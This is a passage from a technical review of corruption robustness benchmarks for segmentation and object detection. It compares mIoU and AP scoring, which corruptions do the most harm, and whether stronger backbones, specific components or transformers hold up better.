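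Distant objects also count for less in mIoU. Suppose one nearby pedestrian covers 50,000 pixels and ten distant ones cover 500 each. A segmentation model that labels the nearby pedestrian perfectly and misses the other ten has an IoU of 50,000/55,000 = 91% for people. A detector that finds only the nearby pedestrian has found one of 11 people, so its AP for people is at most about 9%. On blurred images, the segmentation models tend to miss the distant people.

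AP also falls faster when outlines become less accurate, because it counts a box as right or wrong at each of ten IoU thresholds. In the next table, a detector finds every object without false alarms, and the IoU of all its boxes falls from 95% to a lower value. The second column shows how much of its score a segmentation model would keep if its IoU for a class fell by the same amount.

| IoU under corruption | Share of IoU kept | Share of AP kept |
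|---|---|---|
| 85% | 89% | 80% |
| 70% | 74% | 50% |
| 60% | 63% | 30% |
| 45% | 47% | 0% |

Finally, AP depends on how the detector ranks its boxes. Suppose it finds both cars in the test images and also gives two false alarms. AP50 is 100% if the correct boxes have the highest confidence, but (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 42% if the false alarms do, although the boxes are the same. In semantic segmentation, each pixel takes the class with the highest score, so the model's confidence can fall a long way without affecting mIoU, as long as the correct class still scores highest.

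Mask R-CNN provides some evidence that these differences in scoring matter. Like a segmentation model, it labels pixels, but its masks receive an AP score and cover only people and vehicles. On Cityscapes-C (detection), it keeps only 30.5% of its mask score, compared with 45% for DeepLabv3+, so labelling pixels instead of drawing boxes doesn't by itself protect a model's accuracy under corruption.

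*SemSegBench & DetecBench* applies the same 15 corruptions to both tasks at the same level, but its worst-case scores don't settle the question either, because the minimum for detection also includes the 3D corruptions. Detectors fail almost completely under a few of them, such as motion blur and fog. A fairer test would use the same images and corruptions for both tasks, and compute mIoU over people and vehicles only. Even then, AP would penalise loose boxes and poor ranking more heavily, so the comparison would also need a common measure, such as the fraction of people each model finds.

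## Which corruptions do the most harm, and why?

On Cityscapes, simple pixel noise, snow and frost reduce a good segmentation network to about a quarter of its clean score or less, while a realistic lens blur lowers the score by only two points. The table gives the mIoU, in per cent, of Xception-71, the strongest DeepLabv3+ backbone in Kamann and Rother's study, on three datasets. It also includes GSCNN, the network with the highest clean score on Cityscapes. The noise scores are averages over severity levels 1 to 3, and the other corruption scores are averages over all levels.

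| Corruption | Xception-71, Cityscapes | GSCNN, Cityscapes | Xception-71, VOC 2012 | Xception-71, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean) | 78.6 | 80.9 | 76.7 | 42.4 |
| impulse noise | 10.8 | 2.6 | 57.8 | 20.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 5.5 | 56.6 | 24.0 |
| snow | 18.8 | 12.4 | 43.9 | 16.1 |
| shot noise | 19.4 | 6.8 | 57.6 | 23.3 |
| frost | 20.2 | 32.6 | 50.9 | 19.8 |
| JPEG compression | 40.2 | 12.0 | 68.1 | 34.7 |
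| speckle noise | 41.2 | 24.7 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| saturate | 47.1 | 70.7 | 72.6 | 35.7 |
| intensity-dependent noise | 50.2 | 29.7 | 69.9 | 36.8 |
| spatter | 50.4 | 47.3 | 60.9 | 29.4 |
| glass blur | 52.0 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 19.5 |
| contrast | 58.7 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 25.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 60.4 | 60.1 | 59.5 | 23.9 |
| defocus blur | 60.9 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 26.4 |
| motion blur | 64.1 | 58.9 | 56.5 | 24.4 |
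| fog | 64.1 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 31.3 |
| brightness | 68.0 | 75.9 | 72.1 | 37.2 |
| barrel distortion | 71.0 | 42.7 | 73.6 | 37.1 |
| lens blur | 76.4 | 80.3 | not tested | not tested |

The noise scores would be even lower if they were averaged over all five levels. With shot noise on Cityscapes, Xception-71 averages 19.4% at the three milder levels, so it very likely averages less than 17.9% at levels 4 and 5. That would bring its five-level average for shot noise below its score for snow. Impulse, Gaussian and shot noise are therefore probably the three most harmful corruptions for this network.

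The other networks have similar weak points on Cityscapes. Of the 12 that Kamann and Rother tested, five score lowest under snow, four under impulse noise and three under Gaussian noise. Lens blur does the least damage to all 12.

All these rankings depend on how strong the benchmark's designers made each corruption, because level 3 snow may not be as severe as level 3 fog.

### Ranking the families

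The ranking of corruption families by harm changes from one dataset to another. The next table shows what share of its clean mIoU Xception-71 keeps. It groups the corruptions as in Kamann and Rother's study but leaves out lens blur.

| Family | Cityscapes | VOC 2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise (levels 1 to 3) | 35% | 80% | 62% |
| weather | 49% | 72% | 57% |
| digital | 68% | 88% | 78% |
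| blur | 76% | 70% | 56% |
| barrel distortion | 90% | 96% | 88% |

Blur does less harm than noise, weather or digital damage on Cityscapes, but slightly more than any of them on COCO and Pascal. At least part of this difference comes from the benchmark itself, because the same settings produce relatively milder blur and stronger noise on Cityscapes.

The missing noise levels, 4 and 5, could also change the order on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. Noise would be the most harmful family on PASCAL VOC if Xception-71 averaged less than 43% at those levels, and on ADE20K if it averaged less than 19%. Neither would be a surprising drop from its averages at levels 1 to 3, which are 61% on PASCAL VOC and 26% on ADE20K.

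A family average can also hide large differences between corruptions. Xception-71 averages 38% on the weather corruptions for Cityscapes, with 19% on snow, 20% on frost, 50% on spatter and 64% on fog. A model's measured weather robustness therefore depends heavily on which kinds of weather the benchmark includes.

The averages for weather and digital corruptions depend on which group includes brightness. ImageNet-C counts it as weather, while Kamann and Rother count it as digital. With Kamann and Rother's grouping, Xception-71 scores 15 points lower on Cityscapes under weather corruptions than under digital ones. Moving brightness to weather reduces this difference to 4 points. For ResNet-38, the same move reverses the order, raising the weather average from 33.6% to 38.9% and lowering the digital average from 43.1% to 37.4%.

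GSCNN's category averages change even more if one keeps only the 12 corruptions that the segmentation and detection benchmarks share and groups them as in ImageNet-C, although its scores for individual corruptions stay the same. Its weather average rises from 40% in Kamann and Rother's grouping to 47%, and its digital average falls from 55% to 37%.

### What is known about detectors

The evidence for detectors is less precise because Michaelis and colleagues plot the results for each corruption as curves and give no table of scores. They describe impulse noise as among the most harmful corruptions for Faster R-CNN, and give fog and brightness as examples of large changes to an image that do comparatively little damage. In the segmentation ranking on Cityscapes, impulse noise is also near the most harmful end, and fog and brightness are near the least harmful.

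This isn't enough to rank all four families for detection. Even a full set of averages would not be directly comparable with the segmentation ranking, because the families contain different corruptions in each task. A fair comparison would use the 12 shared corruptions one by one.

### Does a bigger change do more harm?

Michaelis and colleagues tested whether corruptions that change the image more also do more damage. On Pascal-C, they compared Faster R-CNN's rPC for each corruption with two measures of how much the corrupted images differ from the clean ones.

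The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical change in a pixel value:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i)^2}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the clean and corrupted values and $n$ is the number of values. It treats every change alike, wherever it occurs and whatever pattern it forms.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the formula is

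$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

The first fraction compares the average brightness of the patches, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$. The second compares their contrast and pattern, using their variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$. The covariance is high when the same places are light or dark in both patches. Identical patches have an SSIM of 1.

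Faster R-CNN tends to keep slightly more of its score under corruptions that change the pixels more. Its rPC has a weak positive correlation with RMSE (r = 0.45), whereas the correlation would be negative if bigger changes did more harm. rPC also has a weak positive correlation with SSIM (r = 0.48), which is expected because a higher SSIM means that the corrupted image is more like the original.

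Michaelis and colleagues conclude that SSIM captures the effect of corruption better. The direction of the correlation supports them, but it is too weak to make SSIM a useful predictor. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23% of the variation between corruptions. With 15 corruptions, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and neither correlation does.

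An example shows how the two measures can disagree. A grey patch has an average value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, on the 0-to-1 scale, and undergoes three corruptions at level 3. For the contrast corruption, we assume that the patch has the same average as the whole image.

| Corruption, level 3 | What happens to the patch | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| brightness | every value rises by 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
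| impulse noise | 9% of values become 0 or 1 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| contrast | 20% of the contrast remains | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Of brightness, contrast and impulse noise, brightness is the most severe by RMSE but does the least harm to Xception-71 on all three datasets. By SSIM, brightness is the least severe, which matches these results, and contrast and impulse noise are about equally severe. Xception-71 scores almost the same under contrast and impulse noise on PASCAL VOC, at 57% and 58%, but on Cityscapes it scores 59% under contrast and only 11% under impulse noise.

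The first layer of a network helps explain why brightness does less harm than noise. It applies small filters to the image, many of which detect edges by subtracting the values on one side from those on the other. If every value rises by 0.3, the difference stays the same. The brightness corruption therefore hardly affects these filters, except where values exceed the maximum and are clipped.

Impulse noise corrupts only a small share of an image's values, but those values are spread across most small patches of the image. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels reads 27 values, because each pixel has three colours. If 9% of the values in the image are corrupted, a patch has a 92% chance of containing at least one. Even at level 1, where only 3% are corrupted, the chance is 56%. Each corrupted value can look like a sharp edge, so the filters respond strongly where the scene has no edge.

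Fog lies between the two. It changes nearly the whole picture, but the pattern it adds varies mostly gradually, so few of its edges are sharp enough to resemble an object's outline. Fog also reduces contrast. At level 3, a photograph that contains pure white keeps about 29% of its contrast, so the scene's edges are weaker but stay in the same places. Fog can therefore produce a high RMSE and still leave much of the information that a network uses.

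### Noise level still matters within one family

Within the noise family, the size of the change to the image is a good guide to how much harm each type of noise does, although it is a poor guide across different kinds of corruption. The next table gives Kamann and Rother's signal-to-noise ratios (higher means weaker noise), averaged over levels 1 to 3 on Cityscapes, and the mIoU of Xception-71.

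| Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| impulse | 8.6 | 10.8% |
| Gaussian | 10.0 | 14.9% |
| shot | 10.7 | 19.4% |
| speckle | 13.8 | 41.2% |
| intensity-dependent | 17.8 | 50.2% |

The two columns rise in the same order. Intensity-dependent noise, Kamann and Rother's own more realistic model, does the least harm of the five. However, it is also the weakest noise at the settings they chose, so the result doesn't show that networks handle realistic noise more easily. To test that, they would have to compare the noise types at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

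Noise strength doesn't fully explain the difference between datasets. Over severity levels 1 to 3, impulse noise on PASCAL VOC and speckle noise on Cityscapes have similar average signal-to-noise ratios (14.2 and 13.8), but Xception-71 keeps 75% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC and 52% on Cityscapes. The type of noise may explain part of this gap, but the street scenes in Cityscapes may also be harder to segment once they are noisy.

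### The texture explanation

Kamann and Rother suggest that corruptions that damage texture, the fine local pattern of a surface, do more harm than those that leave it largely intact. They count noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression as damaging texture, and blur, brightness, contrast and geometric distortion as preserving it up to a point. They relate this to the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that image classifiers rely heavily on texture.

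The explanation fits their Cityscapes results well. Averaging Xception-71's scores for the corruptions in each group, without lens blur, gives the following shares of its clean mIoU:

| Group | Cityscapes | VOC 2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise, snow, frost and JPEG | 34% | 76% | 60% |
| blur, brightness, contrast and barrel distortion | 79% | 78% | 65% |

On PASCAL VOC, the difference almost disappears. The missing noise levels inflate the first group's 76%, but adding them would lower it by at most 20 points. Even then, the difference would be only half as large as on Cityscapes.

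It is odd to list blur among the corruptions that preserve texture, because blurring removes fine texture. Glass blur also scrambles the positions of neighbouring pixels, and it is the most harmful of the four simple blurs on all three datasets. On PASCAL VOC, Xception-71 scores lower under glass blur than under any other corruption. A more accurate explanation may be that the networks perform worse when local structure disappears, and often worse still when false structure replaces it.

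Snow and frost are among the five most harmful corruptions on every dataset. Both alter texture, but they also hide parts of the scene and make it paler. Their high ranking seems to support the texture explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from altered texture.

A corruption may also do less harm when the training images contain similar damage. Under JPEG compression, Xception-71 keeps 89% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC and 82% on ADE20K, but only 51% on Cityscapes. PASCAL VOC and ADE20K distribute their photographs as JPEG files, so their training images already have mild compression damage. Cityscapes uses PNG files, which lose no detail. The colour results are similar. Under the saturate corruption, Xception-71 keeps 95% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, whose photographs come from many cameras, and 60% on Cityscapes.

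Retraining the Cityscapes model on lightly compressed street scenes would test whether familiarity with compression is the main cause. If it is, the model's score under heavier compression should rise sharply.

Training on stylised images provides some support for the texture explanation. Michaelis and colleagues report that it made detectors more robust to every corruption they tested, but these included changes such as brightness, which leave most texture intact. Stylising also varies colour and contrast, so the improvement can't be attributed to texture alone.

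### Networks that break the pattern

GSCNN has the lowest mIoU of all 12 networks under impulse noise (2.6%) and JPEG compression (12.0%). This is hard to reconcile with the texture explanation, because GSCNN processes object outlines separately and so might be expected to depend less on texture and cope better with noise. However, it has the highest mIoU of the 12 under brightness, contrast, saturate, fog and frost.

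False edges could explain why GSCNN does poorly on noise and JPEG compression. Noise creates isolated bright and dark points, and heavy JPEG compression leaves visible borders between small blocks of the image. Either could disturb a network that looks for outlines. Brightness changes and fog leave the real outlines in place. But Kamann and Rother didn't test this explanation. If GSCNN's training included varied colours and brightness, that alone could explain its strong results on brightness and fog.

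Fog also does considerable harm to some networks. Xception-71 and GSCNN keep more than 80% of their clean scores under fog, but PSPNet keeps only 44% and ICNet 41%. PSPNet's clean score is almost the same as Xception-71's, so low clean accuracy can't explain its larger drop.

Barrel distortion divides the networks even more sharply. All six versions of DeepLabv3+ lose 5 to 8 points, while the other six networks lose 30 to 38. The distortion leaves local texture largely intact, so if the texture explanation were right, all of them should lose little. Kamann and Rother report the difference without explaining it. They used public weights for most of the other six networks, but that can't fully explain the difference, because they trained FCN8s themselves and it loses 30 points.

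According to Kamann and Rother, noise is more pronounced in the early features that DeepLabv3+ passes directly to its decoder, so this link may carry noise into the final prediction. When they removed the link and retrained the Xception-41 version, its mIoU on Cityscapes rose from 21.6% to 27.6% under shot noise and from 43.7% to 49.3% under speckle noise. In the deeper ResNet-101 version, removing the link lowered mIoU under shot noise from 16.3% to 12.1%, possibly because the early features help that network recover detail.

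### Do newer models have the same weak points?

It is unclear whether newer segmentation networks still fail mainly under noise and snow, because the analysis in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses worst-case scores that don't show which corruption was responsible.

On COCO, the 61 detectors still work reasonably well under most corruptions, though they score well below their level on clean images. They fail almost completely under three of the depth-aware "3D" corruptions: fog, blur from a camera moving sideways or up and down, and blur from a camera moving forwards or backwards. Recent models with high scores on clean images, such as Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO, also fail under these corruptions.

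The 3D results seem to contradict the segmentation scores, since Xception-71 keeps 82% of its clean score on Cityscapes under both ordinary fog and motion blur. Depth may be one reason, since ordinary fog ignores distance, but the task, images and corruption strengths also differ. When nearly every detector fails, the setting may be too strong to distinguish between them. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* keeps these 3D corruptions in its worst-case score on the grounds that they are very realistic.

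Detectors that do better on the ordinary corruptions also tend to do better on the 3D ones, but results on the ordinary set would not have predicted such severe failures under fog and motion blur.

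## Do stronger models hold up better?

On COCO-C, detectors with better backbones score higher on corrupted images, but they lose about as many points of AP as weaker ones do. The table gives Michaelis and colleagues' results for nine detectors.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
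| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101-32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |

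ResNeXt is a version of ResNet that splits the filters of each layer into parallel groups (32 or 64 in these models). Faster R-CNN's clean AP rises by 5.0 points from the weakest backbone to the strongest, but the AP it loses under corruption stays between 17.6 and 18.1 points. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector in the study, loses 17.9 points.

A constant loss of $L$ points is enough to make rPC rise with clean AP, because

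$$\mathrm{rPC} = 1 - \frac{L}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

With $L = 18$, the formula gives 64% for Hybrid Task Cascade, close to its actual rPC (32.7 / 50.6 = 65%). Its higher rPC is therefore not evidence that it loses fewer points under corruption.

### Backbones and heads

The claim that better backbones are more robust still has some support, because a better head helps much less than a better backbone under corruption. Replacing ResNet-50 with the largest ResNeXt raises Faster R-CNN's clean AP by 5.0 points and its mPC by 5.2. Keeping ResNet-50 but switching from Faster R-CNN to Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate head, raises clean AP by 4.1 points but mPC by only 1.9. All five detectors with a plain ResNet-50 keep about 50% of their clean score under corruption.

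Cascade R-CNN with ResNet-50 and Faster R-CNN with the smaller ResNeXt have almost the same AP on clean images, 40.4 and 40.1, so their scores on corrupted images can be compared directly. Cascade R-CNN scores 20.1 on corrupted images, and Faster R-CNN scores 22.3.

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on how well the backbone encodes the image, and that a better head can't recover information the backbone has lost. Cascade R-CNN's results may have another explanation. Its head adjusts each box in several stages, so part of its advantage lies in tighter boxes, which count only at the strict IoU thresholds. Corruption that makes boxes less accurate could remove this advantage even if the backbone still encodes the objects well. Comparing AP50 for the two detectors would help separate these explanations.

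Hybrid Task Cascade combines a strong backbone with a better head and additional training data, so its results don't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the head.

Michaelis and colleagues find that the loss is constant across models for individual corruptions as well as for the average, except for the four kinds of blur. The differences for blur must be small on average. If ResNet-50 and the largest ResNeXt lost exactly the same amount under the other 11 corruptions, blur alone would account for the 0.2-point difference in their overall losses, or 0.75 points per kind of blur (0.2 × 15 / 4).

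Deformable convolutions, the filters at the core of InternImage, also improve the backbone. Michaelis and colleagues tested three detectors that use them in the later stages of the backbone.

| Detector | Backbone | Change in clean AP | Change in mPC | Points lost with deformable filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 → 40.0 | 18.2 → 22.4 | 17.6 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 → 41.1 | 18.7 → 23.3 | 17.8 |
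| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 41.3 → 43.4 | 23.4 → 26.7 | 16.7 |

With deformable convolutions, all three gain slightly more on corrupted images than on clean ones, by at most 1.2 points. The loss from corruption therefore shrinks a little instead of staying constant.

The head also matters little in newer measurements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, tested the same five ResNet-50 detectors on COCO-C. Their clean AP ranges from 36.3 to 41.1, but all five keep between 46.5% and 47.2% of it on the corrupted images. Two YOLO models keep more, with YOLOv5s keeping 50% of its clean AP of 39.8 and YOLOv8s keeping 55% of its 46.1. The YOLO models differ from the others in much more than the head, so this comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

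### Do better segmentation networks lose less?

Kamann and Rother tested 12 segmentation networks on Cityscapes. Among the DeepLabv3+ models, those with a higher clean mIoU usually lose fewer points to corruption, so they have a lower rCD, which compares a model's loss with that of a reference model. Among the other networks, rCD rises slightly with clean mIoU.

In a plain average over the 19 corruptions, DeepLabv3+ loses 36.6 mIoU points with MobileNet-V2, 36.4 with ResNet-50, 34.2 with ResNet-101 and about 32 with each of the three Xception backbones. Of the other six networks, the three with a clean mIoU below 70% lose 35 to 37 points, and the three above 77% lose 39 to 42.

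The improvement within DeepLabv3+ seems to depend more on the type of backbone than on clean accuracy. Xception-41's clean mIoU is only 0.7 points higher than ResNet-101's, but it loses 2.3 fewer points under corruption. From Xception-41 to Xception-71, clean mIoU rises by 0.8 points, but the drop under corruption stays the same. Much of Xception's advantage is on noisy images. Averaged over the five kinds of noise, Xception-71 scores 27.3% and ResNet-50 scores 17.1%, although their clean scores differ by only 2.0 points.

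Kamann and Rother suggest that Xception may rely more on shape and less on texture than ResNet does, but they didn't test this. Their rule has exceptions on other datasets: Xception-65 on PASCAL VOC and the two ResNets on ADE20K.

Comparing whole networks can't separate the backbone's effect from that of the rest of the model. Yang and colleagues make a cleaner comparison between eight segmentation designs that they describe as using a ResNet-50 backbone. Seven of them, including DeepLabv3+ and PSPNet, keep 43% to 46% of their clean mIoU on Cityscapes, 48% to 51% on ADE20K and 57% to 59% on PASCAL VOC. As in detection, changing the later parts of the network makes little difference to robustness.

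The eighth design, Mask2Former, keeps 51% of its clean mIoU on Cityscapes and 53% on ADE20K. On clean Cityscapes images, it scores only 0.4 points higher than CCNet, another of the eight, but on corrupted images it scores 40.8% compared with CCNet's 34.0%. Its region-based design might help, though its training may also differ from that of the others.

### Changing one component at a time

Kamann and Rother also changed individual components of DeepLabv3+ and retrained it on clean images. Three variants each lacked one component: the atrous convolutions in the backbone, the multi-scale stage after the backbone (atrous spatial pyramid pooling, or ASPP), or the long-range link that carries early features to the decoder. A fourth added global average pooling, which averages each feature map over the whole image and so adds information about the whole scene. A fifth replaced ASPP with the Dense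 Prediction Cell, a module that an automated search found by maximising accuracy on clean images.

The next table gives each variant's mIoU (%) on Cityscapes with the Xception-71 backbone. The last three columns are plain averages of the published scores.

| Variant | Clean | Impulse noise | All noise | All blur | All 19 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard model | 78.6 | 10.8 | 27.3 | 62.8 | 46.8 |
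| without atrous convolutions | 77.9 | 5.7 | 20.1 | 61.2 | 44.1 |
| without ASPP | 73.9 | 14.7 | 28.0 | 60.6 | 45.3 |
| without the long-range link | 77.9 | 9.3 | 26.5 | 63.4 | 46.1 |
| with global average pooling | 78.6 | 8.4 | 22.9 | 64.1 | 46.1 |
| Dense Prediction Cell instead of ASPP | 78.8 | 2.8 | 19.2 | 62.0 | 43.6 |

The model with the Dense Prediction Cell has the highest clean score but the lowest average under corruption, with an mIoU of only 2.8% under impulse noise. Kamann and Rother suspect that the architecture search fitted the module too closely to clean images. They also suggest that the module captures fewer object sizes than ASPP because it begins with a single, closely spaced atrous convolution. This second explanation doesn't fit the noise results well, since the model without ASPP handles noise slightly better than the standard one.

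The harm from the Dense Prediction Cell also depends on the backbone. The cell lowers the average score under noise for five of the six backbones, but raises it from 17.1% to 20.4% for ResNet-50. It improves clean accuracy only for ResNet-50 and Xception-71. Kamann and Rother note that the original search for the cell used Xception-71, which could explain why the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to noise is so clear for that backbone.

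Atrous convolutions help against noise in several backbones. Removing them lowers mIoU at the mildest level of Gaussian noise by 12.2 points for Xception-71, 10.8 for ResNet-101 and 8.0 for ResNet-50. They also help against blur, because neighbouring pixels in a blurred image are nearly identical and a filter that skips some of them takes in more information. For ResNet-101, removing atrous convolutions lowers mIoU under defocus blur by 3.8 points.

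ASPP mainly improves general accuracy. Removing it lowers Xception-71's mIoU by 4.7 points on clean images but by an average of only 1.5 on corrupted ones. The model without ASPP therefore loses fewer points to corruption, but it is less accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

Removing the long-range link improves Xception-41's results under noise but lowers ResNet-101's mIoU from 39.9% to 30.3% under intensity-dependent noise. Global average pooling raises Xception-71's score by 3.9 points under glass blur but lowers it under every kind of noise.

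Small differences between these variants deserve caution because Kamann and Rother trained each of the 36 combinations of six backbones and six variants only once on Cityscapes. Their results therefore don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. For example, removing atrous convolutions halves Xception-71's score under impulse noise but raises Xception-65's from 10.6% to 14.8%.

Several of the effects disappear on other datasets:

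| Component | PASCAL VOC 2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| atrous convolutions | no benefit against blur | little effect |
| ASPP | large benefit | benefit for most backbones |
| long-range link | harmful under noise for Xception-41 and Xception-71, but not Xception-65 | little effect for most backbones |
| global average pooling | clear benefit for every backbone | slight benefit |
| Dense Prediction Cell | harmful, especially with Xception-71 | slightly harmful with Xception-71 |

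Atrous convolutions don't help against blur on PASCAL VOC. Kamann and Rother attribute this to the dataset having few small, distant objects, which models without atrous convolutions often miss on Cityscapes. They suggest that design choices matter less on ADE20K because the models are much less accurate to begin with.

Global average pooling on PASCAL VOC shows the same pattern as in detection. It raises clean mIoU by up to 2.2 points and improves the scores under corruption, but rCD rarely falls below that of the standard model, so the improvement under corruption comes from the models being better in general.

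### Transformers

Both benchmarks originally tested convolutional networks. Transformers were used later in SegFormer (2021), a segmentation network, and FAN (2022), a family of backbones explicitly designed for robustness. In the Cityscapes tests by Hamscher and colleagues, SegFormer with ordinary training kept a slightly larger share of its clean mIoU than DeepLabV3+ did.

A detector whose backbone was designed for robustness can still lose a lot of accuracy. *Differences in Detection* (2026) compares the individual predictions of a Mask R-CNN with a small FAN backbone on clean and corrupted COCO images. Under Gaussian noise at level 3, the detector is "still very much affected". Under the noise it also finds a few objects that it missed in the clean images, so the change in AP combines many lost detections with a few new ones.

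The best recent evidence on backbones comes from open-vocabulary detectors. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, tested six families of them under pixelation, motion blur and simulated air turbulence. Unlike the COCO-C version, their pixelation smooths the enlarged image. One family, GLEE, comes in three versions with different backbones and similar training:

| Version | Backbone | Clean AP | AP with pixelation | Points lost | Share kept |
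|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 50% |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L (transformer) | 60.3 | 42.2 | 18.1 | 70% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 (transformer) | 61.7 | 51.8 | 9.9 | 84% |

The two transformer versions of GLEE, GLEE-Plus and GLEE-Pro, differ by only 1.4 points in clean AP, but under corruption GLEE-Pro loses little more than half as many points as GLEE-Plus. The difference is unusually large for pixelation, however. Pathak and colleagues find that Swin-L and EVA-02 are about equally robust to turbulence and motion blur.

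Detectors with the same backbone also degrade by similar amounts. With Swin-L, GLIP keeps 67% of its clean AP under pixelation, GLEE-Plus 70% and MM Grounding DINO 71%, although the rest of their designs differ. Changing the detector's pretraining data has little effect. Four versions of MM Grounding DINO with the smaller Swin-T backbone, each pretrained on different data, keep between 58% and 61%.

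Larger detectors keep a larger share of their clean AP in these tests, and size and robustness correlate at 0.68 to 0.78 on COCO. But larger models also tend to have deeper backbones and higher clean accuracy. If every model lost the same number of AP points, those with higher clean AP would keep a larger share, so part of the correlation may come from how the share is calculated, although Pathak and colleagues treat it as independent of a model's absolute performance. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, parameter count was only weakly related to the robustness of segmentation networks.

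It is less clear which part of the backbone is weakest. Pathak and colleagues find that the features of clean and pixelated images differ most in the early layers of transformers. But Yang and colleagues find that in ResNet-18, the share of features that stay stable under noise and fog shrinks in deeper layers. The two studies use different networks and different measures of stability, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

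Yang and colleagues also show that changing the early layers can improve robustness. Their training method selects the most stable filters in the first stage of the backbone and replaces the others with altered copies of them. It raises the mPC of the five ResNet-50 detectors by 0.5 to 0.7 points. It also raises Mask2Former's score on corrupted Cityscapes by 6.3 points, but lowers its clean mIoU by 2.0.

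### Backbones with large-scale pretraining

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are backbones trained on very large collections of unlabeled images. They are unrelated to the DINO detector in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*. On Cityscapes-C (detection), *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) compares a Faster R-CNN built on DINOv2 with two methods for improving detection on unfamiliar images. The paper's own method, Cauvis, has an mPC 6.3 points higher than the DINOv2 detector and 13.8 points higher than OA-DG, the best earlier method.

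If both figures are percentage points, the DINOv2 detector beats OA-DG by about 7.5 points without a special method for robustness. A stronger backbone would then help more than OA-DG's training techniques, although the two detectors may differ in other ways. Cauvis's further gain suggests that pretraining leaves room for improvement. On a corrupted version of the driving dataset BDD100K, where the detector and backbone are the same, Cauvis's advantage is smaller (43.6 mPC compared with 41.3).

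*DINOv3* (2025) keeps the backbone fixed and trains a detector with 100 million parameters on top of it. It reports record results on COCO and a particularly large lead on COCO-O, a set of images that differ from ordinary COCO photographs in style and conditions. COCO-O doesn't use the COCO-C corruptions, so this is only indirect evidence that DINOv3 would do well on COCO-C.

The study also reports effective robustness, which measures how far a model exceeds the score expected from its clean accuracy. The same idea applies to COCO-C, where detectors with a plain ResNet-50 keep about half their clean AP. At that rate, Hybrid Task Cascade, with a clean AP of 50.6, would be expected to score about 25.3 on corrupted images. It scores 7.4 points more, so by this measure it is more robust than the ResNet-50 detectors, even though it loses about as many points as Faster R-CNN. The answer depends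 on whether one expects a better detector to lose a fixed number of points or a fixed share of its clean AP.

### Does robustness on ImageNet-C carry over?

Most detectors and segmentation networks start with a backbone trained to classify ImageNet pictures. If robustness carried over to these tasks, developers could choose a backbone by its ImageNet-C score. Yamada and Otani (2022) tested this in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* with four backbones: an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained for robustness with the augmentation methods ANT and DeepAug+, and Swin-T, a transformer of similar size without such training.

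They first froze the backbones and trained only the heads, Mask R-CNN for detection on COCO and UperNet for segmentation on ADE20K. The table shows what percentage of its clean score each model lost. The last column weights the families by their number of corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Task | Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | All 15 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 29.3 |
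| Detection | ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 23.9 |
| Detection | DeepAug+ | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Detection | Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 21.3 |
| Segmentation | ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Segmentation | ANT | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 20.1 |
| Segmentation | DeepAug+ | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Segmentation | Swin-T | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 17.2 |

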